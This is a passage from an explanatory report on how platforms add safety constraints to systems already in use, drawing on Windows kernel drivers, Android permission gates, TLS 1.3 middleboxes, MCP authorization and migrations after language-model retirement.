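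The driver belonged to Falcon, a product of the American security company CrowdStrike that monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike frequently sent Falcon small files with new instructions for detecting threats. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirmed from crash reports that, after one such update, the driver tried to read memory outside the area it was supposed to use. The error crashed Windows because the driver ran in the kernel; in user mode, it would have stopped only Falcon. The driver also loaded during startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

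The driver had registered to be notified of file operations through the same kind of interface that Field had recommended in 2006 as an alternative to patching. Microsoft had moved the vendors to supported interfaces, but a faulty product using them could still crash the machine. Installed products had also come to depend on the new interfaces.

According to Microsoft, vendors want to be in the kernel because a driver there can see activity across the whole system, load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs, and process heavy network traffic quickly. It is also harder for an attacker to disable, even for one with administrator rights. Microsoft recommended keeping only a small part of a product in the kernel, to collect data and block actions, and moving the rest to user mode. It said the tasks that could move included reading update files, which is what the product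 was doing before the crash.

A Microsoft spokesperson suggested that European regulators shared the blame, pointing to a 2009 agreement with the European Commission that gave security vendors "the same level of access to Windows that Microsoft gets" (Euronews, 2024). The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security. It again denied that its interventions were at fault (Crofts and Hirst, 2024, *Antitrust law is no impediment to Microsoft's IT security, EU Commission says*).

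The wording the spokesperson cited requires equal access, which Microsoft could also provide by taking its own security products out of the kernel. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington, quoted in Dark Reading's *Microsoft boosts device security windows resiliency initiative*, wanted Microsoft to close the kernel but acknowledged that everyone with kernel drivers, including Microsoft, would have to rewrite them. The agreement therefore seems to have made a ban more expensive for Microsoft without forbidding it.

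### Moving security products out of the kernel

In September 2024 Microsoft invited security vendors and government officials to a meeting about what a replacement for kernel access would need, but it did not announce a ban. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists the difficulties they discussed, including speed outside the kernel and protection against tampering. The Slovak vendor ESET called continued kernel access "imperative" and said it would support changes only if they did not weaken security, slow products down or limit customers' choice.

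From April 1, 2025, antivirus companies had to meet new requirements to keep the right to have their drivers signed. Windows will not normally load an unsigned driver. In June, Microsoft gave selected vendors a first private version of the Windows endpoint security platform, which lets antivirus products run in user mode. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reports that dozens of outside vendors had contributed to the engineering.

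That November, Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) extended the effort to drivers for printers, cameras, networking and other devices. Microsoft expected much less code to run in the kernel over the coming years, but it promised to keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers. Graphics drivers, for example, would stay in the kernel because moving them would make them too slow.

The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, a security product running in user mode registers with Windows for specific events, and Windows notifies the product when they occur and can block the action on its behalf. The first release covers files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks resources such as open files. Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas covered, although many vendors use kernel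 drivers to collect it.

Eight companies, including Microsoft, have announced products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft Defender should follow in the first quarter of 2027, ESET's product in February, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by the middle of the year. In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) calls the transition partial. He thinks Microsoft involved the vendors in the design to avoid accusations that it favors Defender.

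The change may be only partial. CrowdStrike says the platform will "augment" the kernel-level protection its customers already have, which suggests that Falcon will keep a kernel driver. That driver could still crash the machine, though a smaller one with fewer jobs should do so less often. Microsoft has built the replacement but has not yet removed the vendors' kernel access or set a date for doing so. This has kept the vendors cooperative. Once the first products ship, it will be clearer whether this approach will get their code out of the kernel.

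### Permissions on Android

On Android, Google's operating system for phones, each app runs separately from the others and needs permission to reach anything sensitive, such as the camera, the contacts or the phone's location. Before version 6.0, a user installing an app saw a list of the permissions it would get and had to accept them all or go without the app. She could not, for example, install a puzzle game but stop it from reading her contacts.

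Android 6.0, released in October 2015, let users decide about each kind of sensitive access separately. Apps now had to ask while running, typically when they first needed the camera or the contacts. Users could refuse and keep using the rest of the app, and they could change their decision later in the phone's settings. Android still granted less sensitive permissions, such as internet access, automatically at installation.

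Developers had written more than a million apps assuming that an installed app had every permission on its list. If Android had suddenly started denying those permissions, many of the apps would have crashed because they had no code to handle a denial. Google avoided this with a *version gate*, a rule that applies a constraint only to programs that declare they were built for a newer version of the operating system.

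### How the version gate works

Google gives each set of functions that Android offers to apps a number, called an API level. Android 5.1 has API level 22 and Android 6.0 has 23. Every app declares a *target API level*, the newest level its developer has prepared it for. An app that targets level 22 can still run on a newer phone, which treats it largely as Android 5.1 would have.

| App's declared target | On a phone with Android 5.1 or earlier | On a phone with Android 6.0 or later |
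|---|---|---|
| Level 22 or lower | Gets all permissions at installation | Gets all permissions at installation, but the user can withdraw sensitive ones in the settings |
| Level 23 or higher | Gets all permissions at installation | Must ask for sensitive permissions while running |

Suppose the puzzle game targets level 22 and its user has just bought a phone with Android 6.0. The phone shows her the old list of permissions, and she accepts all of them by installing the game. If she later turns off the game's access to her contacts in the settings, the phone warns her that the game was made for an older version of Android and may stop working properly. When the game then requests her contacts, Android generally returns an empty list instead of an error, so the game keeps running as if she had no contacts.

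Once the developer raises the target to 23, the game has to check for permission before each use of the contacts, ask if it doesn't have it, and handle a refusal. If the developer raises the target without adding this code, the game will probably crash when it first tries to read the contacts. People who already have the game keep the permissions they gave it when the update arrives, so only new users are asked. The developer can't go back, because Android rejects updates that move an app from the new permission system to the old one.

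By staying at level 22, the developer avoided rewriting and testing the game. The developer also kept a more favorable form of consent, since users who wanted the game had to grant every permission first, then find the right settings page to revoke any they objected to. Raising the target brought other restrictions too, because all the gated changes up to the target level apply to the app. An app that moved straight to level 26, for instance, also had to accept Android 8.0's limits on background activity. A developer who objected to any one of these changes had a reason to put off all of them.

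### Delay and Google Play's deadlines

Developers whose apps asked for more than they needed had the strongest incentive to wait, and these were the apps that users had most reason to restrict. The developer of a navigation app risks little by asking for the phone's location when the user wants directions. But a puzzle game that asks for her contacts in the middle of a level is likely to be refused, so its developer gained more from keeping the old list.

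Google closed the gap through Google Play, its app store. In December 2017 it announced that new apps would have to target at least level 26 from August 2018, and updates to existing apps from November 2018. The minimum level would rise every year.

The 2018 deadlines did not affect apps whose developers had stopped updating them. In 2022 Google announced that Play would hide apps with very old targets from new users whose phones ran a newer version of Android. People who had already installed such an app could still get it from Play, even on a new phone.

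The store's rules did not cover apps installed from elsewhere. Android 14, released in 2023, blocks the installation of any app that targets a level below 23, wherever it comes from. Google told developers that some malware had been targeting level 22 to avoid the permission system introduced in 2015. Apps already on a phone stay there when its owner upgrades. After introducing that system, Google took three years to set a deadline for active developers and eight to block new installations of apps that avoided it.

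### Exempting a platform or a declared version

Microsoft and Google let different people decide which programs were exempt. On Windows, the exemption depended on whether a computer ran the 32-bit or 64-bit edition, so neither an antivirus company nor a criminal could exempt its own program on someone's 64-bit computer. On Android, the developer set the number that determined whether the constraint applied. This helps developers who need time to adapt, but it also lets others avoid the constraint altogether, and the two groups look alike from outside.

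Microsoft's method needed little enforcement, because no one had to track down old programs or persuade their developers to do anything. But it depended on a hardware change that Microsoft did not schedule and that forced vendors to rewrite their drivers anyway. In 2024 there was no such change to use. Security products already ran in the 64-bit kernel, so Microsoft had to build a substitute for kernel access and negotiate its adoption. The method also leaves users of the old platform without the protection until that platform disappears.

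A maker can add a version gate whenever it publishes a new version, and each program can move when it is ready. But without a deadline, the gate may leave the worst cases exempt indefinitely. To enforce a deadline, the maker must control something developers need. Google controlled access to its store, and the later rule in Android 14 covered developers who did not use the store. Microsoft has similar power over antivirus companies through driver signing, but has so far used it to raise the standard for kernel drivers rather than end their use.

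The maker of the furniture wholesaler's agent could likewise apply its ban on outside emails only to setups that declare a newer version. The office could then change its morning routine before switching to that version. But the consultant's published template would still declare the old version, so every new office that copied it would start with the power the maker was trying to remove. Google dealt with this problem by setting its first deadline for new apps three months before the one for updates to existing apps. The agent's maker could similarly refuse the old version to new customers at once and give existing customers a later deadline.

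## TLS and MCP: adding security to protocols already in use

A protocol is a set of rules that separate programs use to exchange messages. Microsoft can release a new version of Windows and Google can close its store to old apps, but no company can update every program that uses a protocol, because many organizations write and run those programs. A protocol's maintainers can only publish a new version and hope that others adopt it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web traffic, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, were both already in use when their maintainers tried to make them safer.

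### How browsers and servers agree on a version

Before a browser loads a secure page, it exchanges a few messages with the server, called the *handshake*, to agree on a TLS version and encryption keys. The browser's first message used to give the newest version it supported. A server that supported only an older version was supposed to reply with that version and continue the connection.

Some servers disconnected when a browser offered a newer version of TLS than they supported, instead of replying with an older one. Sullivan, in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, explains that such mistakes go unnoticed because they cause no trouble until a newer version appears. When browsers adopted TLS 1.2, the faulty servers stopped working with them. To avoid breaking websites, browser makers had the browser retry with older and older versions until one worked. But an attacker on the network could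 fake the failures and push the browser down to SSLv3, a predecessor of TLS. In October 2014 researchers published POODLE, a flaw in SSLv3 that let such an attacker read encrypted information. Firefox removed the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

TLS 1.3 dropped outdated encryption methods and encrypted more of the handshake. In 2016, scans found that more than 3% of servers disconnected when a browser offered TLS 1.3, so the designers stopped using the original version field to announce new versions. A browser now always puts TLS 1.2 there and lists the versions it supports in an *extension*, an optional field that servers should ignore if they don't recognize it. Most servers did ignore it, and the designers thought they had solved the problem.

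### Devices between browser and server

Many offices, schools and mobile networks pass web traffic through a *middlebox*, a device that monitors or filters it. Some middleboxes only read the unencrypted parts of the handshake. Others, called intercepting proxies, decrypt the traffic by posing as the server to the browser and as the browser to the server.

According to Sullivan, makers of middleboxes often test them against observed traffic rather than the specification. Handshakes had contained the same fields for about twenty years. TLS 1.3 removed several that no longer had a purpose, such as a session number and a message announcing the switch to encryption, and some middleboxes treated a handshake without them as an error. These devices depended on details that the designers considered cosmetic, which is an example of Hyrum's Law.

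In February 2017 Chrome and Firefox began turning on TLS 1.3 for some of their users. The table shows the share of connections that succeeded with the original design and with the remedy the browser makers eventually found.

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, Firefox to Cloudflare | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Original design, Chrome to Gmail | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| With the remedy, Firefox | 98.42% | 98.37% |
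| With the remedy, Chrome | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Some connections always fail, so the difference between the columns matters more than either figure. In the original Chrome test, TLS 1.3 caused about 60 extra failures per 1,000 connections. In October 2017 Eric Rescorla, the standard's editor, reported extra failures of about 3.4% for Chrome, 1.5% for Firefox and almost none for Facebook. The companies measured different groups of users in different ways, so these figures don't show that one company's software was better.

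The averages also don't show how unevenly the failures were distributed. A user behind a faulty middlebox could lose access to every site that supported TLS 1.3, while most other users noticed nothing. SecurityWeek's *TLS Bug in Blue Coat Proxy Breaks Chromebooks, PCs* describes such a failure at Montgomery County Public Schools in Maryland, after computers there automatically updated to version 56 of Chrome or Chrome OS. The network used a Blue Coat proxy that could not handle TLS 1.3. An employee reported that thousands of machines had stopped working and that the Chromebooks flickered between the login screen and a "Network not available" message.

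Google said it had told Blue Coat about the change months earlier and that Blue Coat had not tested its product properly. Google still released a Chrome update that turned TLS 1.3 off again. Neither Google nor the schools could fix the proxy's software, so disabling the new protocol was the only quick remedy Google had.

### Making the new handshake look old

Bringing back the retries would have reopened the path that POODLE attackers used, so browser makers disguised the new handshake as a resumed TLS 1.2 session. When a browser reconnects to a server it has recently visited, TLS 1.2 lets them resume their earlier session with a shorter handshake, in which the server does not send its certificate, the document that proves its identity. A middlebox can't see a certificate in a TLS 1.3 handshake either, because TLS 1.3 encrypts it. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers websites,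 explains that browsers completed the disguise by filling the old session field with a made-up value. The designers also put back the message announcing the switch to encryption. *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode*, a proposal for the newer protocol QUIC, notes that neither the field nor the message has any meaning.

The disguise brought failures down to about the level of TLS 1.2, but finding it took a long time. Google engineer Adam Langley writes in ImperialViolet's *TLS 1.3 and Proxies* (2018) that faulty proxies delayed TLS 1.3 by more than a year while his colleagues tested one variation after another. Each test had to reach users in a browser release, which could take months. Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 turned the protocol on for everyone in the first half of 2018, and its share of connections to Cloudflare's sites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6%. The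 final standard followed in August 2018, after four years of design work, according to *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* by Holz, Hiller and colleagues.

The additions did not weaken the encryption, but everyone who writes TLS software now has to include them. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla), the current edition of the standard, still contains a "legacy" version field that always gives the number for TLS 1.2. It also skips extension number 40, probably because of a faulty product. Benjamin (2017) reported in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* that some Canon printers failed because their software already used that number for an abandoned experiment, while TLS 1.3 had given it to an essential part of its handshake. He expected few owners to update their printers and suggested choosing another number, and the standard now uses 51.

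One safety check was delayed even longer. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 ends up using an older version, it puts a marker in the random number it sends to the browser. A browser that also supports TLS 1.3 treats the marker as a sign of possible interference and closes the connection. Some proxies made by Cisco and Palo Alto Networks copied the server's number instead of generating their own, so the browser received the marker and closed the connection as if the proxy were an attacker.

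Google told Cisco about the fault in December 2017, and Cisco released a fix the following August. *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2018) explains that Chrome 70 still shipped that October with the check switched off, relying on another protection in the handshake. According to Chromium's *TLS 1.3*, Chrome 72 enforced the check only for certificates from publicly trusted authorities. Intercepting proxies can't use such certificates, so they kept working. This exemption is narrower than Android's version gate, which let any developer avoid the permission rules by declaring an old version. To get Chrome's exemption, an attacker would need a certificate from a private authority that the user's computer already trusted.

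### GREASE and random ordering

The disguise made TLS 1.3 work on existing networks but left the next change exposed to the same problem. David Benjamin, the Google engineer who reported the printer and proxy faults, proposed GREASE to keep new software from acquiring such faults. The name comes from Langley's comparison of an unused part of a protocol to a hinge that rusts shut. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves sets of meaningless values for the fields in which a browser lists what it supports, and the browser adds some of them at random. A server should ignore any value it doesn't recognize, so a faulty one fails immediately, while its developers are still testing it, instead of years later when thousands of copies are in use.

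The programming language Go applies the same idea to its hash tables, called maps, by deliberately varying the order in which a program goes through their items. A programmer who relies on a particular order will probably see a test fail. Neither method prevents every kind of reliance. Programs can come to rely on the varying order itself, and GREASE would not have revealed the fault in Canon's printers, which accepted other unknown extensions and failed only on number 40. Sullivan adds that Benjamin designed GREASE for servers, not middleboxes.

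Thomson and Pauly (2021) argue in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* that a protocol can change only in ways that its users regularly practice. Email programs constantly receive unfamiliar header fields, the labeled lines at the top of a message, so they have to be able to skip them, and adding new ones causes little trouble. The TLS field in which a browser names the website it wants could in principle hold several types of name, but designers defined only one. Software now handles the field so inconsistently that they have given up on adding others.

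Thomson and Pauly regard GREASE as a limited substitute for real use. It tests only a small part of what a real change would involve, it could not have protected the old method of choosing a TLS version, and it requires enough participants to accept some failures. They also recommend encryption, which hides details so that outsiders can't depend on them. Langley gives the example of certificate compression, which engineers had long wanted but expected middleboxes to interfere with. It became practical only once TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificates.

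A protocol can also recover after its users have stopped tolerating change, but recovery is difficult and disruptive. Some servers in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could not handle an extension called EDNS. Other operators worked around them for years, then agreed to remove the workaround on the same day in 2019. This took an enormous amount of coordination, and a few sites whose servers still had the fault became unreachable for most people.

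### How MCP added authorization

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 so that any agent could use any compatible tool. An agent's software contains an *MCP client*, which sends requests to an *MCP server*, a program that offers tools such as database search. If the wholesaler's accounting company ran an MCP server, the finance agent could use it to look up purchase orders.

MCP began as a way to connect an application to servers on the same computer, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). Such a server runs under the user's own account and can't be reached from outside, so it doesn't need a login. Developers soon put servers on the internet, where anyone can send them requests, but the first specification did not require those servers to check who sent them.

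Later revisions added rules based on OAuth, a standard that many websites already used. With OAuth, the treasurer logs in on the accounting company's own page and approves the agent's request. The agent then receives an *access token*, a temporary pass with limited powers, and never learns her password. The table is based on Zhou and colleagues' history and the protocol's published lists of changes.

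| Revision | Authorization rules for remote servers | Effect on existing software |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirement | None |
| March 2025 | OAuth becomes the standard method; clients should be able to register automatically | Servers that adopt OAuth need a login; the original method of remote connection becomes deprecated |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server that each token is for | Clients need to request tokens differently and can no longer send requests in batches |
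| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further permissions when they need them; a new method of identifying clients becomes the preferred one | Automatic registration still works, as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which service sent a login response and keep each service's credentials separate | Software has to work without the opening handshake and sessions; automatic registration becomes deprecated |

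Most of these rules close gaps that earlier ones left. Under the March 2025 rules, a malicious server might have obtained a token meant for another service. The June list from Model Context Protocol (2025) says clients must name the server to prevent this. The November list from Model Context Protocol (2025) lets an agent start with few permissions and request more later, so users don't have to approve everything at the start.

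Automatic registration shows how quickly people can come to depend on a security feature. Normally a developer registers a program by hand with each service that issues tokens. That's impractical when any agent may connect to any server, so the March 2025 revision recommended letting programs register themselves. By the time of Zhou and colleagues' study, 1,118 of the 2,428 servers using OAuth advertised this feature. The latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) deprecates it but keeps it available for services that don't yet support the replacement. It also introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal, so automatic registration should remain until at least July 2027.

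The most disruptive changes in that revision have little to do with authorization. An MCP client and server used to begin with a handshake and could then keep track of a continuing session, but now every request must be self-contained. The Agentic AI Foundation expected modest updates for servers that only look things up, but said those that rely on sessions or control a browser might need substantial redesign. As with Android's target levels, a developer who postpones the difficult changes may also postpone the security checks.

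Sources disagree about whether MCP requires authentication (establishing who is calling). *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) treats OAuth as mandatory for remote servers since June 2025. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) notes that the protocol does not enforce it, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports the security company Bitsight's view that authentication is technically optional. The disagreement seems to arise because the rules set out how a server should handle authorization but let its operator decide whether to use it.

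### How many servers run without authentication

In the best recent measurement, Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices, for traces of MCP and found 28,715 possible servers. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers then checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

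Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Another 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed key or token. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one server, which its operator had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names and addresses. The share of servers that expose something valuable is therefore lower than 40.55%, but a login requirement in the first specification might have prevented that leak.

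*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, though some of these were protected by a key. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.55%, but the two studies located their servers in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that security worsened. An earlier survey, Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, found 1,862 servers. Goldberg checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to anyone who asked. Practice has probably improved since then, but the studies used different methods, so it's unclear by how much.

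A server can use OAuth and still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. They could test only servers that allowed automatic registration and were open to outsiders, so the result may not hold for other servers. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the servers tested. This helps explain why the maintainers want to replace automatic registration and why its existing deployments are a problem.

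A hosting company can enforce a login on every server it hosts, which the specification cannot do. Smithery does this for the MCP servers it hosts for other developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found no open servers there, compared with 35% of those hosted elsewhere. The 35% is rough because it rests on only seven open servers, but the absence of open servers on Smithery follows from how its system works. Defaults for new servers may also spread quickly, because 41.6% of the servers Padilla found in one scan had disappeared three days later. However, short-lived experiments probably account for much of that turnover, and a server holding real customer records is likely to stay in use much longer.

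### Deliberate variation in an agent's behavior

An agent's maker could try something like GREASE to stop users from relying on unspecified behavior. If the wholesaler's agent had occasionally shuffled the payment list from its first week, the treasurer might have learned not to pay from the top, or she might have told the agent to sort by due date and relied on that written instruction instead of an accidental order.

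It is hard to choose how often the agent should shuffle the list. If it does so on 1% of mornings, an office has only an 18% chance of seeing a shuffled list in its first 20 working days, so most offices would settle into a routine before seeing one. At 20%, the chance rises to about 99%, but the office gets an average of four shuffled lists in that time. Agents already vary by accident, and that doesn't always prevent reliance. The office treats the letters to suppliers as certain even though the agent skips them on about 3% of mornings.

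Retries make the problem worse. If a list looks wrong, the clerk may run the agent again and forget about it. Benjamin describes the same difficulty with GREASE, where automatic retries can hide a server's fault if a browser changes its behavior on every connection. He recommends keeping each variation fixed for a period such as one software release. An agent's maker could likewise concentrate variation in a trial week, when the office is still checking the results.

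The larger difference is that GREASE has almost no effect on a correctly written server, which ignores the extra values. A shuffled payment list is less useful even to a treasurer who has made no mistake, and she may pay the wrong invoices before she notices. Variation is safer in details that a well-built setup can ignore, such as the wording of a status message, but it can still cost money. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, servers should list their tools in the same order every time, partly because model providers can reuse earlier processing when a prompt begins the same way.

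Rehearsing a likely constraint may be more useful than varying the agent's work. Thomson and Pauly mention switching off nonessential features to see whether other participants can manage without them. The agent's maker could give notice and then turn off email to outside addresses for one morning, and the office would discover that only the agent had been asking suppliers for missing order numbers.

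Pauses could work the same way. In the latest MCP revision, every result is labeled as complete or as waiting for more input. If servers rarely use the second label, developers may write software that ignores it, and a confirmation step added later will break that software. The wholesaler's agent could have put a similar label on its payment list and requested a few harmless confirmations during the trial week. The intern would then have had to write a script that waits for a complete list. These requests would have delayed some early lists. They should stop once the setup handles a pause correctly, because people who have to approve harmless requests every day tend to stop reading them.

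## Applications built on language models: what happens when the model changes or is retired

A hosted language model stops working as soon as its provider turns it off, unlike an old version of a protocol, which keeps working as long as the programs at both ends support it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly retire older models. The day a deprecated model or service stops answering requests is its *shutdown date*. Like a safety constraint, a retirement takes something away from people who already depend on a model. Because it happens on a known date, it shows how long people take to adapt to a change they cannot refuse. Providers also change models that stay in service, often without announcing it, and users may find out only when their own work goes wrong.

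### Matching code changes to shutdown dates

Kim searched GitHub for *commits* (recorded changes to a project's code) whose messages named a retired model alongside words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", and found 22,555 from 2024 to September 2026. Kim compared them with the dates on the providers' deprecation pages and kept 5,139 that seemed to move a project off a particular retired model or service. Of these, 3,933 concerned models and services that had already shut down.

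Keyword searches pick up many irrelevant commits. A commit that mentions Claude 3 Haiku might only delete its name from a catalog, or might switch a project to that model instead of away from it. Two graduate researchers independently read a sample of 300 commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The share was lower among commits made before the shutdown dates, so the raw counts exaggerated how many projects had migrated in time.

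Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by its share of genuine migrations. Suppose a search finds 100 commits before a shutdown, 40% of them genuine migrations, and 100 after it, 80% of them genuine. The raw count puts half the migrations after the shutdown, but 80 of the 120 genuine ones, or two thirds, happened then. In the real data, the correction raised the share of late migrations from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

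### How late the migrations were

The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations that missed the shutdown date, only 9% came within a week of it and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. In 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and 73% were late afterwards, although the later migrations came sooner after the shutdown.

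A late commit doesn't prove that an application had been broken for weeks. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to an application in use. Another 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Since 82% of migrations were late, roughly a third of all migrations clearly repaired something that had stopped working. The real proportion could be higher, because programmers don't always describe the fault they are fixing. The study also leaves out projects that broke and nobody repaired.

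Some developers learned that a model had been retired only when their application received a "not found" error. A provider's email may go to a contractor who set up the account, so Kim suggests that providers also put a warning in the model's responses. The warning would reach the running program, but someone would still have to check the program's logs to see it.

In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure from its users. Developers often write code that catches an error and returns something harmless in its place. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the intern's script worked this way, it might upload an empty payment list to the bank each morning and report success.

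### How much a longer notice helps

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. The table groups Kim's figures by length of notice, using the uncorrected matches.

| Notice | What the provider retired | Migrations | Share after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | Five groups of Claude models | 1,703 | 86% |
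| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 98% |
| 179–183 days | DALL-E, GPT-4 Turbo Preview, o1-mini and GPT-4 Vision Preview | 264 | 81% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o Realtime Preview | 105 | 71% |
| 365 days | Assistants API | 217 | 14% |

In the first week after three of the Claude shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. After OpenAI closed the Assistants API, its service for building assistants, they made only about twice as many.

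Kim estimated the effect of notice with a regression on the *odds* of a late migration, meaning the number of late migrations divided by the number on time. The corrected coefficient on the natural logarithm of notice days is −1.36. If a provider multiplies its notice by *k*, the odds are therefore multiplied by *k*^−1.36. For a provider that triples its notice from 60 days to 180, that is

3^−1.36 ≈ 0.22

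The corrected late share for Anthropic's retirements is 89%, which is odds of about 8.1 (0.89 / 0.11). Multiplying those odds by 0.22 gives about 1.8, which corresponds to a late share of about 64% (1.8 / 2.8).

The actual retirements with about 180 days' notice did worse than this, with 81% of migrations late. Much of the estimate's size therefore seems to come from the Assistants API, which is a problematic case. Developers had to rewrite code to leave it, not just change a model's name, and this may have made them plan ahead. Kim also collected the data only about a month after the API shut down, and across the study just 27% of late fixes arrived within a month. If fixes for the Assistants API arrive at the same pace, its late share will eventually be about 37%, which is still less than half the share for the Claude models.

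Notice length is also hard to separate from the provider, since the short notices were all Anthropic's and the long ones all OpenAI's. The comparison included only 13 retirements, and the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data show that most projects miss a 60-day deadline and suggest that a year's notice helps, but they don't show that six months is much better than two.

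A deadline may also have to be firm to make developers hurry. Google first gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an "earliest" shutdown date, then set March 31, 2026, and later moved it to June 1. Developers migrated at a nearly constant 23 to 29 commits a week from February through July, with no rush before either date and no surge in repairs afterwards. Kim could not tell whether Google had switched the model off gradually or these projects relied on it less.

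### What it takes to replace a model

In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. The edits were usually small. The median number of new lines was six for applications that only sent prompts to a model, 63 for those with tools or agents, and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model (one with extra training for a particular job). Applications with agents were just as likely to migrate late as simple ones.

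Some developers use an *abstraction layer*, software that lets an application reach many models through one interface. Only 3% of the migrations happened in projects that already had one, and 70% of those were late, about the same share as in other projects. Kim concludes that a layer makes the repair smaller, but the data only partly support this. The median number of lines added was 20 in projects that already had a layer, 164 in projects that built one during the migration, and eight in projects that used no layer. Applications with layers are probably larger to begin with, so we can't tell from these figures how much work a layer saves.

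Among commits that named the new model, 8% switched to another provider and 16% added a second provider. Projects whose applications had broken were no more likely to switch than the rest. The risk of losing customers therefore puts little pressure on a provider to give longer notice, though Kim could not see customers who abandoned their applications.

Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite for the model's output. Most developers apparently changed the model name, saw the application run again and did no further testing.

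### Requirements missing from the prompt

An application can run without errors on a new model and still behave differently. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, models reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a travel assistant's warnings about the weather. A developer may therefore not notice that a rule for a special case is missing until that case comes up.

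After a move to a later version of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. Some large drops came from updates that looked minor. The May and August 2024 versions were both named GPT-4o, but the August version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

Developers can write every requirement into the prompt, but models follow requirements less reliably when there are many. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Some of the requirements conflicted, such as those about formatting, but models also failed to meet some that had no obvious conflict with the rest.

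*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) reports a similar problem with two small models. In a test that required answering from supplied documents and citing them, adding general-purpose rules to the prompt cut one model's passes from 26 out of 30 to 9. But stricter instructions about output format helped both models extract data. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models can probably follow more instructions at once.

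Yang and colleagues had more success with a program that tried different combinations of requirements and kept the one that worked best. It raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, mainly by leaving out requirements the model met anyway. But a prompt shortened this way relies even more on the model's defaults, so the researchers recommend testing every requirement after each update, including those the prompt leaves out.

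### Tests on newer models

Later studies show that newer models still lose abilities their predecessors had, though they have not repeated the comparison between stated and unstated requirements. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions and tasks. They ran each question and task 50 times on each model and counted a change in success rate only if it was statistically significant and at least 20 percentage points.

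Average scores rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three of Xu and Wu's tests, which covered graduate-level knowledge, difficult mathematics and following instructions. But GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the items in each test. These losses were not visible in the averages because it improved on more items than it got worse on. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so everyday tasks may change less often.

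The move to GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the damage can depend on how a customer uses the answers. On the instruction-following test, the score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under loose marking, which ignores surface details of format. A person reading the answers might see no difference, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often. In the finance office, the treasurer could be satisfied with a payment list even though its format stops the intern's script.

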